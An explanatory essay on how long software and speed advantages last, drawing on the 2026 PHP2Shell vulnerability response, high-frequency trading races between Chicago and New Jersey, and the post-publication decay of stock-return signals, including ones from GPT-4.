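# How long computational advantages last when rivals can respond quickly

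## What a computational advantage is and how long it lasts

A computational advantage is a lead over rivals that comes from software, algorithms, data or computing speed, and that its holder can use at once without building much physical infrastructure. Trading firms seek one in latency arbitrage, where they profit from a price change before others have updated their quotes. A cryptographer gains one by breaking a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. Whoever can make two different files with the same fingerprint can pass one off as the other. An attacker has one if they know of a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's maker. A company whose AI model is stronger than everyone else's may also have one.

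A lead that depends on factories or fieldwork takes a long time both to gain and to lose. The United States tested an atomic bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in 1949. Soviet scientists knew that a bomb would work, and spies had told them a good deal about how, but the Soviet Union still had to build the reactors and plants. Of the roughly 130,000 people in the Manhattan Project at its peak, the vast majority were construction workers or operators. Similarly, a drug company that is ahead in clinical trials keeps part of its lead even if it publishes everything, because a competitor's patients take just as long to recover. Software requires no such construction from either the leader or the follower, so it is much less clear how long a lead in software is worth having.

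Software that lets a leader act within hours may also let rivals respond within hours. A recent example is PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language that runs a large share of the web. The flaws allowed a stranger to run code on someone else's server without logging in. According to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, the first attempts came on 17 October 2026. PHP's developers released patches on 21 October, which removed the flaws only on systems where someone installed them, and mass activity began shortly afterwards. Both sides then acted within a day. Deniz (2026), in *php2shell*, describes securing more than 300 websites in 24 hours, while a researcher took about 19 hours to break into an unpatched server baited with $2,000 in Bitcoin. The damage seems to have stayed limited at first. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed,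 but mass attacks remain elusive* describes the situation late that month.

But the defenders' fast day came at the end of a very slow response. A PHP developer had found the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The Foundation, which pays several of the language's core developers, is unusually candid about why the response took two years.

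### The three stages of a response

Response time is the time rivals need to notice an advantage, develop an answer and put it into use. Computers have sped up some parts of each stage, but other parts are nearly as slow as before.

Machines have made the most visible difference in noticing. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, who maintains a web library for the programming language OCaml, received a private report of a flaw in it. Before repairing the flaw, he pointed his own AI agent at the code and gave it only a rough hint about where to look. The agent had a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, in under a minute, as Cornelißen (2026) recounts in *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff*. Madhavapeddy then posted the proposed repair in public so that others could check it. About ten minutes later, his server logs recorded strangers probing for that flaw. Schneier (2026),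 in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, concludes from the episode that a rumour of a flaw is now enough for an agent to find it.

Something similar happened with PHP. In 2024 its developers suspected that attackers could exploit the memory flaw, but nobody found a concrete way to do it. The security firm Calif began an audit on 30 July 2026 and reported a working attack twelve days later, on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day.

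Still, rivals have not noticed an advantage until someone believes the warning. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explains that no report gets a verdict until a member of the team has read it and tried to reproduce it. Between the start of July and mid-October 2026, the team published 15 confirmed flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The PHP Foundation attributes the large number of reports to AI-assisted research. AI also helps the team check and group the reports, but a person makes every decision, so some of the time that machines save in searching for flaws is spent reading reports.

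Developing an answer looks like the most computational stage, but PHP's response got stuck there. The team drafted several repairs, and *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) lists their problems: one broke compatibility with older programs, another opened a new way to knock servers offline, and a third forced changes on thousands of extensions that outsiders maintain. The team decided by consensus, feared shipping the wrong choice, and had few people who knew that part of the code well. Work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation itself calls the delay "a structural failure". Even after Calif's report made the repair everyone's top priority, 71 days passed before the release.

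An attacker has no such committee and needs only one working exploit, while the defenders had to find every place in the code where the faulty pattern occurred. Volker Dusch, a security engineer at the Foundation, said in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, an interview with Barnes (2026), that missing a single place would have meant another release. Another release did follow. On 19 November, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported seven more critical repairs, one of which dealt with an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell.

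Copying the repaired files takes seconds, but getting people to copy them can take a day or never happen at all. The PHP project publishes source code, Barnes explains, and most users never touch it. They get PHP from Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat or ready-made Docker images, and other people build further images on top of those. Each of these suppliers has to package the repair. When news of the flaws leaked on 20 October, the developers moved the release forward by only one day, because distributors were still packaging the repair and an immediate release would have left many users with no easy way to update. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes how operators spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the fixed package and how to tell that it had arrived. Deniz could be quick because an inventory of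 which server ran which version already existed, along with tools to update them all.

Deploying a fix also gives attackers information. The distributor Chainguard published repaired images more than six hours before the agreed time. This protected its own customers, but attackers could study the fix to target everyone else. According to Dusch, anyone can now turn a patch into an exploit much faster than before.

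The mix of machine time and human time varies widely between fields. A trading firm that wants to match a rival's program can often notice, rewrite and redeploy without outside approval. Replacing a cryptographic standard requires many organisations to agree, and then all of them to act. Faster computers shorten the first kind of response much more than the second. They also shorten attacks, so a general speed-up need not favour either side.

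### Window, conversion time and half-life

The window is the period in which an advantage works, from its first use until the response is in place. For PHP2Shell it opened on 17 October at the latest, since earlier attempts may have gone unseen, and it closed on each server when that server was patched. On a website whose operator patched within a day of the patch's release, the window lasted about five days. Many other servers run outdated versions of PHP, and on some of those it may never close. Security researchers track a related quantity, the time to exploit, which runs from a patch's release to the first observed attack. For PHP2Shell it was minus four days, because the first observed attack came before the patch.

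The window equals the response time only if rivals start from nothing when the advantage is first used. PHP's developers had a head start of more than two months, so although their patch came 71 days after Calif's report, it came only four days after the first observed attacks. By the strict definition, PHP2Shell was therefore not a zero-day when the attacks began, because the developers already knew about it. If a holder stays hidden, rivals don't begin to respond until someone notices, and the window can last for years.

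How much harm or profit the holder of an advantage can produce within its window depends on the conversion time, which is the time the holder needs to turn the advantage into a gain that the rivals' response cannot undo. An advantage can decide a contest only if its conversion time is shorter than its window.

Suppose that an intelligence agency can read a foreign ministry's messages for 30 days, until the ministry changes its cipher. If the agency wants the names of the ministry's informants and needs 10 days to collect them, it finishes with 20 days to spare. The ministry's loss is permanent, because changing the cipher can't make the names secret again. If the agency instead wants to follow a negotiation that will end in 60 days, the same 30 days of access cover only the first half of the talks, and the ministry can still change its position in the second half.

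Conversion times in computer crime can be very short. Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, an article published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, relay the security company GreyNoise's account of a campaign against a print-management program used by schools and offices. On 31 August 2026, a single operator set a few hundred AI agents to work on two flaws in the program that had become public four days earlier. The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. They went from an empty workspace to the first real break-in in under four hours. The next morning they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds, and GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries. A patch installed the following week would fix the flaws, but it would not by itself remove an intruder or recover files already copied.

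The campaign also shows why the test is worded "only if": a gain made within the window must also be large enough to matter. The attacker converted well within the window and gained access to several hundred organisations, half of them schools. That is serious for the victims but does not decide any larger contest.

So far the advantage has been either on or off. Many advantages fade instead. A trading signal, a measurable pattern that predicts returns, may earn a little less each month as more firms trade on it. The convenient measure is then the half-life, h, the time in which the value of the advantage falls by half. Under exponential decay,

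value(t) = value(0) × 2^(−t/h),

so that with a half-life of ten days an eighth of the original value is left after thirty.

The two descriptions can apply to the same advantage. A complete patch immediately ends an exploit's usefulness on any one server, but the exploit loses value gradually across all the world's servers because their owners install the patch at different times. This decline will rarely follow the formula closely. Careful operators patch in the first days and neglected servers stay vulnerable long after, so the decline has a longer tail than a constant half-life would predict.

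A half-life also makes sense only for a lead that shrinks, as most do. The essay *Decisive Economic Advantage* points to Britain's early monopoly on machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors, both of which eroded through diffusion, imitation and diminishing returns. It then considers ways a lead in AI might compound instead. For instance, better AI could speed up AI research, or income from AI could pay for more computing hardware, which would produce better models and more income. The hardware route is a conversion in the sense used here, because the holder uses a software lead, which rivals can copy, to get data centres, which they have to build. In the essay's simulations, a follower responds only once the income gap is apparent, and a measure that works when the leader's income is twice the follower's may fail when it is five or ten times as large. Noticing late therefore does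 a follower more harm when the lead is growing than when it is fading. The essay presents these results as a study of how such systems behave, not as calibrated forecasts.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The largest claim about computational leads concerns AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, in technology and in other respects, large enough for a single AI project "to achieve complete world domination". He was concerned with the first mover, the party that uses an advantage before anyone else, and with whether a lead of months could be enough if progress became very fast. The first mover is not always the first discoverer. For example, PHP's own developers came across the memory flaw two years before the first recorded attempt to exploit it.

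Whether a technology is enough for world domination depends on what everyone else has. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry adds that domination may be a much higher bar than the power to destroy, since a ruler may have to be safe from existing and future attacks. An AI system that destroyed civilisation and itself would have caused a catastrophe without holding a decisive strategic advantage. In the terms above, Bostrom's concept is the extreme case of conversion, in which the gain can't be undone because no rival is left in a position to respond.

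### Why known cases may mislead

Evidence about how long advantages last comes from cases that became public, usually because a rival noticed. It may understate how long secret advantages last, because it leaves out the best-kept ones. Some secret advantages become public only years later. For example, academic researchers discovered two of the central ideas of public-key cryptography in 1976 and 1978, and for years histories of the field began with their work. Cryptographers working in secret for the British government had known both ideas since the early 1970s.

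## How rivals close speed gaps in high-frequency trading

High-frequency trading firms use computers to buy and sell securities within fractions of a second, and part of their profit depends on acting before other firms do. These races provide unusually good evidence about short-lived advantages. Exchanges record every message they receive, including those that arrive too late, so researchers with access to the records can study failed attempts as well as successes. Firms also have reason to notice a rival's new advantage quickly, because they start losing races they used to win.

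### One race, step by step

The best-known races start near Chicago, where a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, trades on exchanges in New Jersey. When the future's price changes, the fund's price should follow.

Suppose a market maker, a firm that constantly offers both to buy and to sell, is offering 1,000 shares of the fund at $500.01. A large order in Chicago then pushes up the price of the future, raising the value of a share of the fund to $500.05. The offer in New Jersey is now stale, and whoever accepts it pays 4 cents too little per share. The news takes about four milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to arrive from Chicago, and several firms receive it at almost the same time. Each sends an order to buy at $500.01, to be canceled if it can't trade immediately.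 The market maker receives the same news and sends a message to withdraw its offer.

The exchange processes these messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a buy order comes first, its sender gains $40 at the market maker's expense. Traders call this sniping. The other buyers get nothing, and the market maker is notified that its cancellation came too late. If the cancellation comes first, nobody trades. A firm needs a lead of only a microsecond (a millionth of a second), and a larger lead earns it nothing more.

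Because all of these firms react to public information, *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) attributes the profit to the design of the exchange. Even if every firm received the news at the same instant and used identical equipment, the exchange would still have to process one message first, and its sender would earn the profit.

### Shorter opportunities, steady profits

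To see how competition affected this profit, Budish and colleagues compared the prices of the Chicago future and the fund, millisecond by millisecond, from 2005 to 2011. Over longer periods the two prices moved together almost perfectly, but over a few milliseconds the correlation broke down, because news from one market had not yet changed the quotes in the other. They counted an opportunity whenever the gap was wide enough for a trader to profit by buying in one market and selling in the other, and measured how long each opportunity lasted.

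The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. A firm that needed 50 milliseconds to react would have been fast enough for more than half of the opportunities in 2005 but fewer than half in 2011. Yet the profit per opportunity hardly fell, and competition did not make opportunities rarer. This one trade was worth an estimated $75 million a year.

The profit held steady because it depends on how far the price jumps in Chicago and how much stock is still on offer at the old price in New Jersey. Neither changes when the snipers get faster.

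The same need not hold in every market. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) measured how quickly traders on cryptocurrency exchanges complete two-step trades that exploit inconsistent prices. For one type of these trades on Binance, the most volume originally came from trades whose steps were 70 to 80 milliseconds apart. By the last months of the data, almost all of the volume came from trades whose steps were under 10 milliseconds apart. Here the profit per trade fell as well, which the study tentatively attributes to stronger competition. One possible reason for the difference from Chicago is that some price gaps open gradually, so a faster trader takes the profit while the gap is still small, whereas a sudden jump in Chicago creates the whole gap at once.

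### Why firms spend the prize on speed

In Budish and colleagues' model, firms must pay for speed to compete. Suppose N equally fast firms each spend c a year on speed. One acts as market maker, and the other N − 1 try to snipe its outdated quotes before it cancels them. The yearly prize, L, is the amount the market maker would lose if it never cancelled in time.

With equal speed, each firm's message is equally likely to arrive first. A sniper therefore earns L/N a year. The market maker loses L × (N − 1)/N to the snipers, but it also earns R from the spread, the difference between its buying and selling prices, which ordinary investors pay. Firms can switch between the two roles, so both must pay equally well:

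R − L × (N − 1)/N = L/N, which gives R = L.

Investors pay the whole prize, L, through the spread. New firms enter as long as each firm's share of the prize, L/N for N firms, covers the cost of speed, c. Entry stops when L/N = c, so total spending on speed, N × c, equals the prize.

For example, if the prize is $75 million a year and speed costs each firm $15 million, five firms will race. The market maker collects $75 million from investors, loses $15 million to each of the other four firms, the snipers, and keeps $15 million. All five spend everything they earned on speed.

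Suppose one sniper finds a faster link and wins every race. It can take the whole $75 million until the others buy the same link or give up. If the new link raises the yearly cost of competing to $25 million, only three firms can afford to stay. The leader then has no speed advantage over the remaining firms, two firms have left, and investors still pay $75 million. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the contest as a prisoner's dilemma in which each firm has to invest so that the others don't pick it off, although together they gain nothing from it.

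In the model, anyone with the money can become as fast as the leaders, so no firm earns a lasting profit. Real firms differ from one another more than firms in the model do. In Swedish data, for instance, faster high-frequency traders earned significantly more than slower ones.

### From cable to microwave

The link between Chicago and New Jersey shows how the response works when a firm has to build something. In August 2010 a company called Spread Networks opened a fibre-optic cable that took a shorter route than any before it and used faster equipment. Traders could lease capacity on it. But light travels through glass at only about two-thirds of its speed in air, and a chain of microwave towers can send a signal through the air along an almost straight line. Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest (2013), in *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York*, reconstructed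 the new microwave routes from public licences. Bhattacherjee, Aqeel and colleagues (2020), in *A Bird's Eye View of the World's Fastest Networks*, repeated the exercise seven years later. Their estimates give this sequence:

| Route | In use from | One-way time | Cost to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier fibre | before August 2010 | 7.25–7.95 ms | – |
| Spread Networks fibre | August 2010 | 6.65 ms | about $300 million |
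| Microwave networks licensed by 2012 | probably early 2011 | 4.2–5.2 ms | about $8 million each |
| Fastest microwave network in 2020 | – | 3.96 ms | – |

The first microwave network had all its licences by autumn 2010, so Spread's cable may have been the fastest route for little more than half a year after it opened. A licence doesn't prove that a network was transmitting, so Laughlin and colleagues also looked for signs of faster transmission in market data. On 558 trading days, they measured how soon orders for the fund changed after a price change in Chicago. The first reactions came after 6 to 7 milliseconds in autumn 2010 and after 3 to 4 milliseconds in August 2012. Reaction times fell gradually, as one would expect if firms switched to microwaves one after another.

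The rivals who built microwave networks faster than the cable paid a small fraction of what it had cost. The faster microwave networks were also generally cheaper than the slower ones, because a straighter route with fewer towers saves both time and money. Skill in planning the route mattered most. Rivals needed a physical chain of towers, so their response took months, and this makes the case a borderline example of a computational advantage. Laughlin and colleagues thought that a builder in a hurry could finish a network 6 to 12 months after starting to apply for licences.

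The cable kept some of its value because it could carry terabits per second, while all 15 microwave networks together managed about 3.4 gigabits. In 2018 the telecommunications company Zayo bought Spread Networks for $127 million, well under half of the $300 million the cable had reportedly cost. A trading firm that leased the line could earn money from it on the first day, but Spread needed years of leases to recover its costs, and by then the line was no longer the fastest.

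Once everyone used microwaves, there was little speed left to gain. The best time from the CME to a data centre in Secaucus fell only from 4.00 milliseconds in 2013 to 3.962 in April 2020, and a signal moving at the speed of light would need 3.955. Bhattacherjee and colleagues found nine working networks on that route. The fastest, New Line Networks, was 0.4 microseconds ahead of a network that had completed its route only in 2020. Another competitor, National Tower Company, had shut down in 2018.

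In the presentation *Global Perspective on Low Latency*, Tyc (2019), co-founder of the network operator McKay Brothers, predicted that the three best networks would be within a microsecond of each other by the end of 2019. The prediction was almost exactly right for the route to Nasdaq, but on the route to the New York Stock Exchange the third network was still 27 microseconds behind the first. These rankings are based on tower positions and leave out radio delays, which could reverse the order of the closest competitors.

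With so little to gain along the route, firms competed over its last few hundred metres. In the London Review of Books (2019), Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who studies these markets, describes how the trading firm Jump bought a field beside the CME's data centre so that it could place its antenna closer, which saved about a microsecond. Jump's two main rivals had to build antennas nearby. Then a new tower went up inside the data centre's grounds, at least 30 metres closer than any of their antennas, and all three firms had to move to it.

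A firm can also close a gap by renting access to a faster network. According to Quincy Data's *McKay Brothers and Go West Combine Forces to Reduce Network Latency* (2025), a consortium of trading firms called Go West arranged for McKay to run a faster network between Chicago and Tokyo from late January 2026. Any client can buy the same speed as the consortium's members. Subscribers to such a network gain an edge over firms on older routes, but not over each other.

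### Who wins the races

Ordinary market data include only orders that took effect, so they omit failed attempts by traders who lost a race. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) instead used the London Stock Exchange's complete message records, which Britain's financial regulator obtained using its legal powers. The records covered 43 trading days in autumn 2015 and, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, contained 2.2 billion messages. The study identified races by finding failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel at the moment someone else succeeded.

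An average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. With margins this small, the exchange's own computers add some luck to the outcome. In about 4% of races, the exchange processed the winning message first even though that message had arrived slightly after a losing one. Races made up about a fifth of all trading in these shares.

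The average race was worth about £2, and in about one in five the winner had lost money a second later. But with 537 races a day in each of 100 shares, the total comes to roughly £27 million a year. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races across the world's stock markets are worth around $5 billion a year. They extrapolated that figure from nine weeks of trading on one exchange, so it is much less certain than the London counts.

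These small sums explain why a brief lead is worth paying for. A firm that wins a race makes its profit within microseconds and keeps it even if a rival later upgrades. At the rate seen in London, a firm that stayed fastest for one month could enter more than a million races.

A few firms won most of the races, and the same firms lost most often. Three firms won 55% of the races and sent the losing messages in 66%. The top six accounted for 82% of wins and 87% of losses. Much of their profit came from firms outside the group. The top six did about 80% of the sniping, while other firms had posted 58% of the quotes that the snipers hit.

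In the model above, slower firms can keep posting quotes that faster firms will snipe and still break even. A slow market maker with the same spread collects $75 million from investors, loses all of it to snipers, and spends nothing on speed.

Fast firms therefore lose their leads over each other quickly but keep earning income from being in the fast group. On the Chicago route, the fastest technology changed within months, yet the trade was still profitable after years of competition. Membership of the group was also fairly stable, at least among the networks. Three of the nine networks that Bhattacherjee and colleagues found in 2020 appear under the same names in the 2012 list. One, Jefferson Microwave, had the most direct route in 2012 and was still among the three fastest in 2020. There is less evidence about the trading firms themselves, because the London data show that a few firms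 dominated but cover only nine weeks, too short a period to show how long that lasted.

A steady profit per race also doesn't guarantee a steady income. Laughlin and colleagues cite an analyst who estimated that the American high-frequency trading industry's revenue fell from $7.2 billion in 2009 to $1.8 billion in 2012 because of stronger competition and lower trading volume.

The gap between fast firms and everyone else can be far wider than the gaps among fast firms. American exchanges sell direct data feeds and contribute to a slower combined feed. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) cites delays of tens of microseconds for the direct feeds, compared with about 1,128 microseconds for the combined feed in 2015 and 2016. The combined feed has since become faster. In dark pools, private trading venues that take their prices from public exchanges, high-frequency traders were on the profitable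 side of 96 to 99% of trades made at stale prices.

More recent data are consistent with continued racing but cannot confirm it. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) found separate transactions at the CME within a few microseconds of each other. Races are the leading explanation, but the exchange's public feed leaves out failed attempts, and the pattern could also come from how the exchange handles incoming orders. Researchers in 2026 still rely on the London records from 2015 for direct evidence of races.

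### Changing the rules of the race

Trading firms can respond to a faster rival only by getting faster themselves, but an exchange or a regulator can make speed less valuable. Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, treat them as simultaneous, and carry out the trades at a single price that balances supply and demand.

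In the earlier example, the market maker would usually have time to withdraw its stale offer before the auction. A sniper who gets the news 5 microseconds earlier benefits only if the news arrives in the last 5 microseconds or so before an auction closes, which happens about one time in 20,000. Even then, several snipers would probably want the same shares and would have to outbid each other, pushing the price towards the true value of $500.05 and leaving little profit. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that removing the races would cut investors' trading costs, measured by the spread, by 17%.

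A speed bump is a smaller change, in which the exchange delays incoming messages. Delaying every message equally achieves nothing by itself, because the messages still arrive in the same order. One remedy is to make the delay random, so that a tiny lead no longer guarantees a win. *When Finance Meets Physics* (2014) describes an early proposal that would have done this. Another remedy is to exempt traders who need protection. The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds but reprices certain resting orders without that delay. Cboe's EDGA exchange proposed delaying orders that would trade against an existing quote while processing cancellations immediately. The US Securities and Exchange Commission rejected that plan in 2020, saying it discriminated unfairly between traders.

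Slowing an exchange does not always help investors. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) reviews research on this, including a model by Albert Menkveld and Marius Zoican. In their model, a market maker on a faster exchange can update its quotes sooner, but ordinary investors' orders in the queue protect it less from snipers. Speeding up the exchange therefore widens the spread only when news is frequent compared with ordinary orders. Another model in the review suggests that when one exchange adds a delay, better-informed traders concentrate on an exchange without one.

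Exchanges also have a financial reason not to end the race, since they sell the fast data feeds and the space beside their computers that racing firms need. By 2021 regulators in several countries had investigated high-frequency trading without agreeing on what to do about it. Rule-makers have thus responded much more slowly than rivals did. A microwave network could overtake a new cable within a year, but continuous trading was still standard more than a decade after Budish and colleagues identified it as the source of the race.

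## How trading signals lose their value once others use them

A fund that buys because a signal predicts a rise pushes the price towards the predicted level, which leaves less profit for the next fund with the same signal. In the race between Chicago and New Jersey, by contrast, a faster rival could take a sniper's profit but did not shrink it.

Suppose a share costs $100 and a signal correctly predicts that it will be worth $104 in a month. Suppose also that each fund using the signal buys enough to raise the price by $1. The first fund pays $100.50 on average and gains $3.50 a share. The second gains $2.50, the third $1.50 and the fourth only 50 cents. A fifth fund finds the share already at $104 and has no reason to buy.

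The first fund benefits when the others follow, because their purchases push the price to $104 sooner. But the next time the signal appears, all four funds try to buy at once. If they split the purchases evenly, each pays $102 on average and gains $2. Traders call this crowding. It reduces the signal's future profits but not the profits a fund has already taken.

### Why some of the gain has to remain

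If information costs money, funds can't keep adopting a signal until it pays nothing. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) explains why. If prices already reflected everything that research could reveal, nobody could recover the cost of doing it. Everyone would stop, prices would no longer reflect what research reveals, and a single researcher could make a profit again.

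In their model, some traders pay a cost, c, to learn something about a share's future value, while the rest look only at its price. The price gives away part of what the informed traders know, because they buy when the news is good. It doesn't give away everything, because the supply of shares also varies at random, so a high price may mean good news or merely few sellers. As more traders pay for the information, the price reveals more of it, and each informed trader has fewer uninformed ones to profit from. Traders stop switching when both groups are equally well off. In the case that Grossman and Stiglitz solve, this happens when

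V(price) / V(information) = e^(2ac).

Here V(price) is the variance of the share's future value for someone who sees only the price, V(information) is the variance for someone who has paid for the information, and a measures how much traders dislike risk. If a × c is 0.05, the ratio is about 1.11, so the uninformed trader faces about 11% more variance. Halving c, the cost of information, reduces this to about 5%. The gap closes only if information is free.

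After costs, the remaining gain leaves informed traders no better off than uninformed ones, much as the trading firms in the speed race spent all the profit at stake on speed. The model has no time scale, so how quickly a signal decays has to be estimated from data.

### Returns before and after publication

Finance journals publish trading signals on known dates, so researchers can compare a signal's returns before and after publication. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 signals from 80 studies. One was momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently risen to keep rising. For each signal, they simulated a portfolio that bought the 20% of shares with the highest predicted returns and bet against the 20% with the lowest. They then compared returns across three periods: the years the original study analysed, the years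 between the end of its data and its publication (nearly five on average), and the years after publication (13 on average).

The average portfolio earned 0.58% a month in the original data. Its return was 26% lower between the end of that data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. With the same declines, a signal that had earned 10% a year would earn 7.4% before publication and 4.2% after it.

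McLean and Pontiff use the second period to separate statistical flukes from competition. If a signal was a fluke, its return should disappear as soon as the original data end, whether or not anyone publishes it. They treat the 26% drop in that period as the most that flukes can explain, because some of it may come from traders who had read a draft and begun to use the signal. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the signal from the publication. For the 10% signal, flukes account for at most 2.6 points of the lost return and competitors for at least 3.2.

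McLean and Pontiff found a 53% drop in returns after publication even when they compared each signal with the others in the same month. This comparison removes any general trend, such as a fall in all such returns that cheaper trading and the growth of hedge funds might have caused over the same decades. After publication, trading volume in the affected shares also rose, and investors bet more heavily against the shares that the signal marked as bad. Returns fell less for signals that relied on small, rarely traded or volatile shares, which are expensive or risky for a competitor to trade.

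Although anyone could read about the signals, investors responded slowly. Returns in the first two years after publication were about as low as they had been shortly before it, and they fell further in the third and fourth years. McLean and Pontiff warn that single-year figures are imprecise, and they know of no theory that predicts how long the decay should take. Still, the response was much slower than in the speed race. A trading firm notices at once that it is losing races, but an investor who reads about a signal has to judge whether it is real, which can take years because its returns vary so much from month to month.

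### Competition or luck

Researchers who test enough patterns will find some that worked only by chance. The usual test statistic, t, measures how far an average return is from zero relative to its random variation, and researchers commonly treat a value above 2 or below −2 as evidence of a real effect. Among 29,000 useless patterns, more than a thousand would typically pass that test.

In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) mechanically combined 242 accounting variables into about 29,000 ratios, kept those with t-statistics above 2, and compared them with 173 published signals over the same periods. After the original sample periods ended, the published signals kept 52% of their returns and the selected ratios kept 50%.

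Mined ratios that no journal article had singled out lost just as much, which weakens the case that publication causes the decline. Other evidence also points to luck. Signals with complicated formulas and signals whose past returns depended on a few extreme observations tend to lose more after publication, as one would expect if researchers had tried many versions and kept the luckiest.

But luck can't explain everything either. The mined ratios kept half of their returns, when pure flukes would have kept none. Many of them also measured the same things as signals that academics published later, such as how much a company invests or borrows. Chen and colleagues looked at the ratios that had worked best from 1963 to 1980, before most of the related papers appeared. On average, these lost none of their returns between 1981 and 2004, although returns due to luck would have disappeared right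 after 1980. After 2004, their returns were typically 20 to 50% of the original level. Chen and colleagues mention that others have attributed this later decline to the spread of the internet and to learning from academic papers.

The two studies also leave it unclear when the losses begin. Chen and colleagues plot the average return over the preceding five years, which declines for five years after the data end and then levels off. A sudden drop in returns would produce the same curve, because the good years take five years to leave the average. But McLean and Pontiff find almost no drop in the first 12 months, which is hard to explain if flukes account for much of the loss. The 32 points are therefore a reasonable estimate of the effect of publication, but the mined ratios make it doubtful that they are a firm minimum.

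### A model of faster decay through AI

AI could speed up crowding by leading many funds to the same signals. Tang (2025), in *AlphaAgent*, argues that language models rely too much on existing knowledge when they propose signals, so their proposals resemble one another. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, turn this idea into a formula for the half-life:

h = ln 2 / (θ + δ).

Here θ is the monthly rate at which a signal would fade without AI, and δ is the extra rate that AI causes. Meng and Chen set θ at 0.012, which gives a half-life without AI of 0.693 / 0.012, or about 58 months. They put today's half-life at 18 months, assuming that 70% of institutions use AI to make predictions and that the correlation between their signals is 0.6.

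For a trading signal to have a half-life of 18 months, it must decay at a total rate (θ + δ) of 0.693 / 18, or 0.0385 per month. Causes other than AI account for 0.012 of that (θ), which leaves 0.0265 for AI (δ). AI would therefore have to erode signals more than twice as fast as everything else combined.

In one of the cases that Meng and Chen consider, δ grows in proportion to adoption. The first 35% of institutions to adopt AI would then shorten the half-life by 30 months, to about 27 months, and the next 35% would shorten it by only nine more.

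Meng and Chen calibrate their model and then simulate portfolios and hedge fund returns. They choose the size of the simulated decline to match a shortening of half-lives from about 60 months to about 18, so the 18 months are not a measurement, and the simulation can't confirm that the shortening happened. It is also puzzling that they divide by the price impact, the amount by which an order moves the price, to obtain δ. Crowding should use up a signal faster when orders move prices further, but in the formula it does so more slowly.

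Evidence from actual funds does not support the assumption that AI makes them trade alike. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* summarises research in which the returns of pairs of AI-driven funds had an average correlation of 0.021, compared with 0.124 for pairs of other funds. AI-driven funds made up about 2.7% of the sample's hedge funds in 2023. Meng and Chen count any institution that uses AI for forecasting, and they model the correlation of signals rather than returns, so the figures are not directly comparable. Even so, funds acting on strongly correlated signals should have had more similar returns than this.

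Crowding also means that funds holding the same shares may all need to sell them at once, a risk that a signal's half-life does not measure. Meng and Chen cite August 2007, when quantitative funds with similar holdings cut their positions together and suffered extreme losses.

### Measured decay of signals from language models

The clearest measurements come from Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, whose 2025 version covers October 2021 to May 2024. They asked GPT-4 whether news headlines about 4,123 American companies were good, bad or neutral for the companies' share prices. Prices reacted to most news immediately but often kept drifting in the same direction for another day or two, especially for small companies and bad news. Lopez-Lira and Tang simulated a portfolio that bought shares with good news and bet against those with bad news.

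They measured its performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility of the returns. A yearly ratio above 1 is good for most investments.

| Period | Sharpe ratio of the GPT-4 portfolio |
|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 |
| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 |

A constant half-life of about 12 months fits these four figures well. That is shorter than the 18 months in Meng and Chen's model, but one signal over less than three years is weak evidence about signals in general.

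Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that the spread of language models caused the decline, though they call their evidence only "suggestive". But OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so the fall from 6.54 to 3.68 happened almost entirely before the public could use either. Other machine-reading methods may have improved during 2022, or the results in the first three months may have been luck. GPT-4's knowledge ended in September 2021, so it may also have become less useful as companies changed.

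Hardly anyone could have earned the early returns with GPT-4, because the signal had lost much of its value before the model came out. The figures also leave out trading costs. The portfolio required new trades every day, and Lopez-Lira and Tang think only firms with very low costs, such as market makers, could have profited from it.

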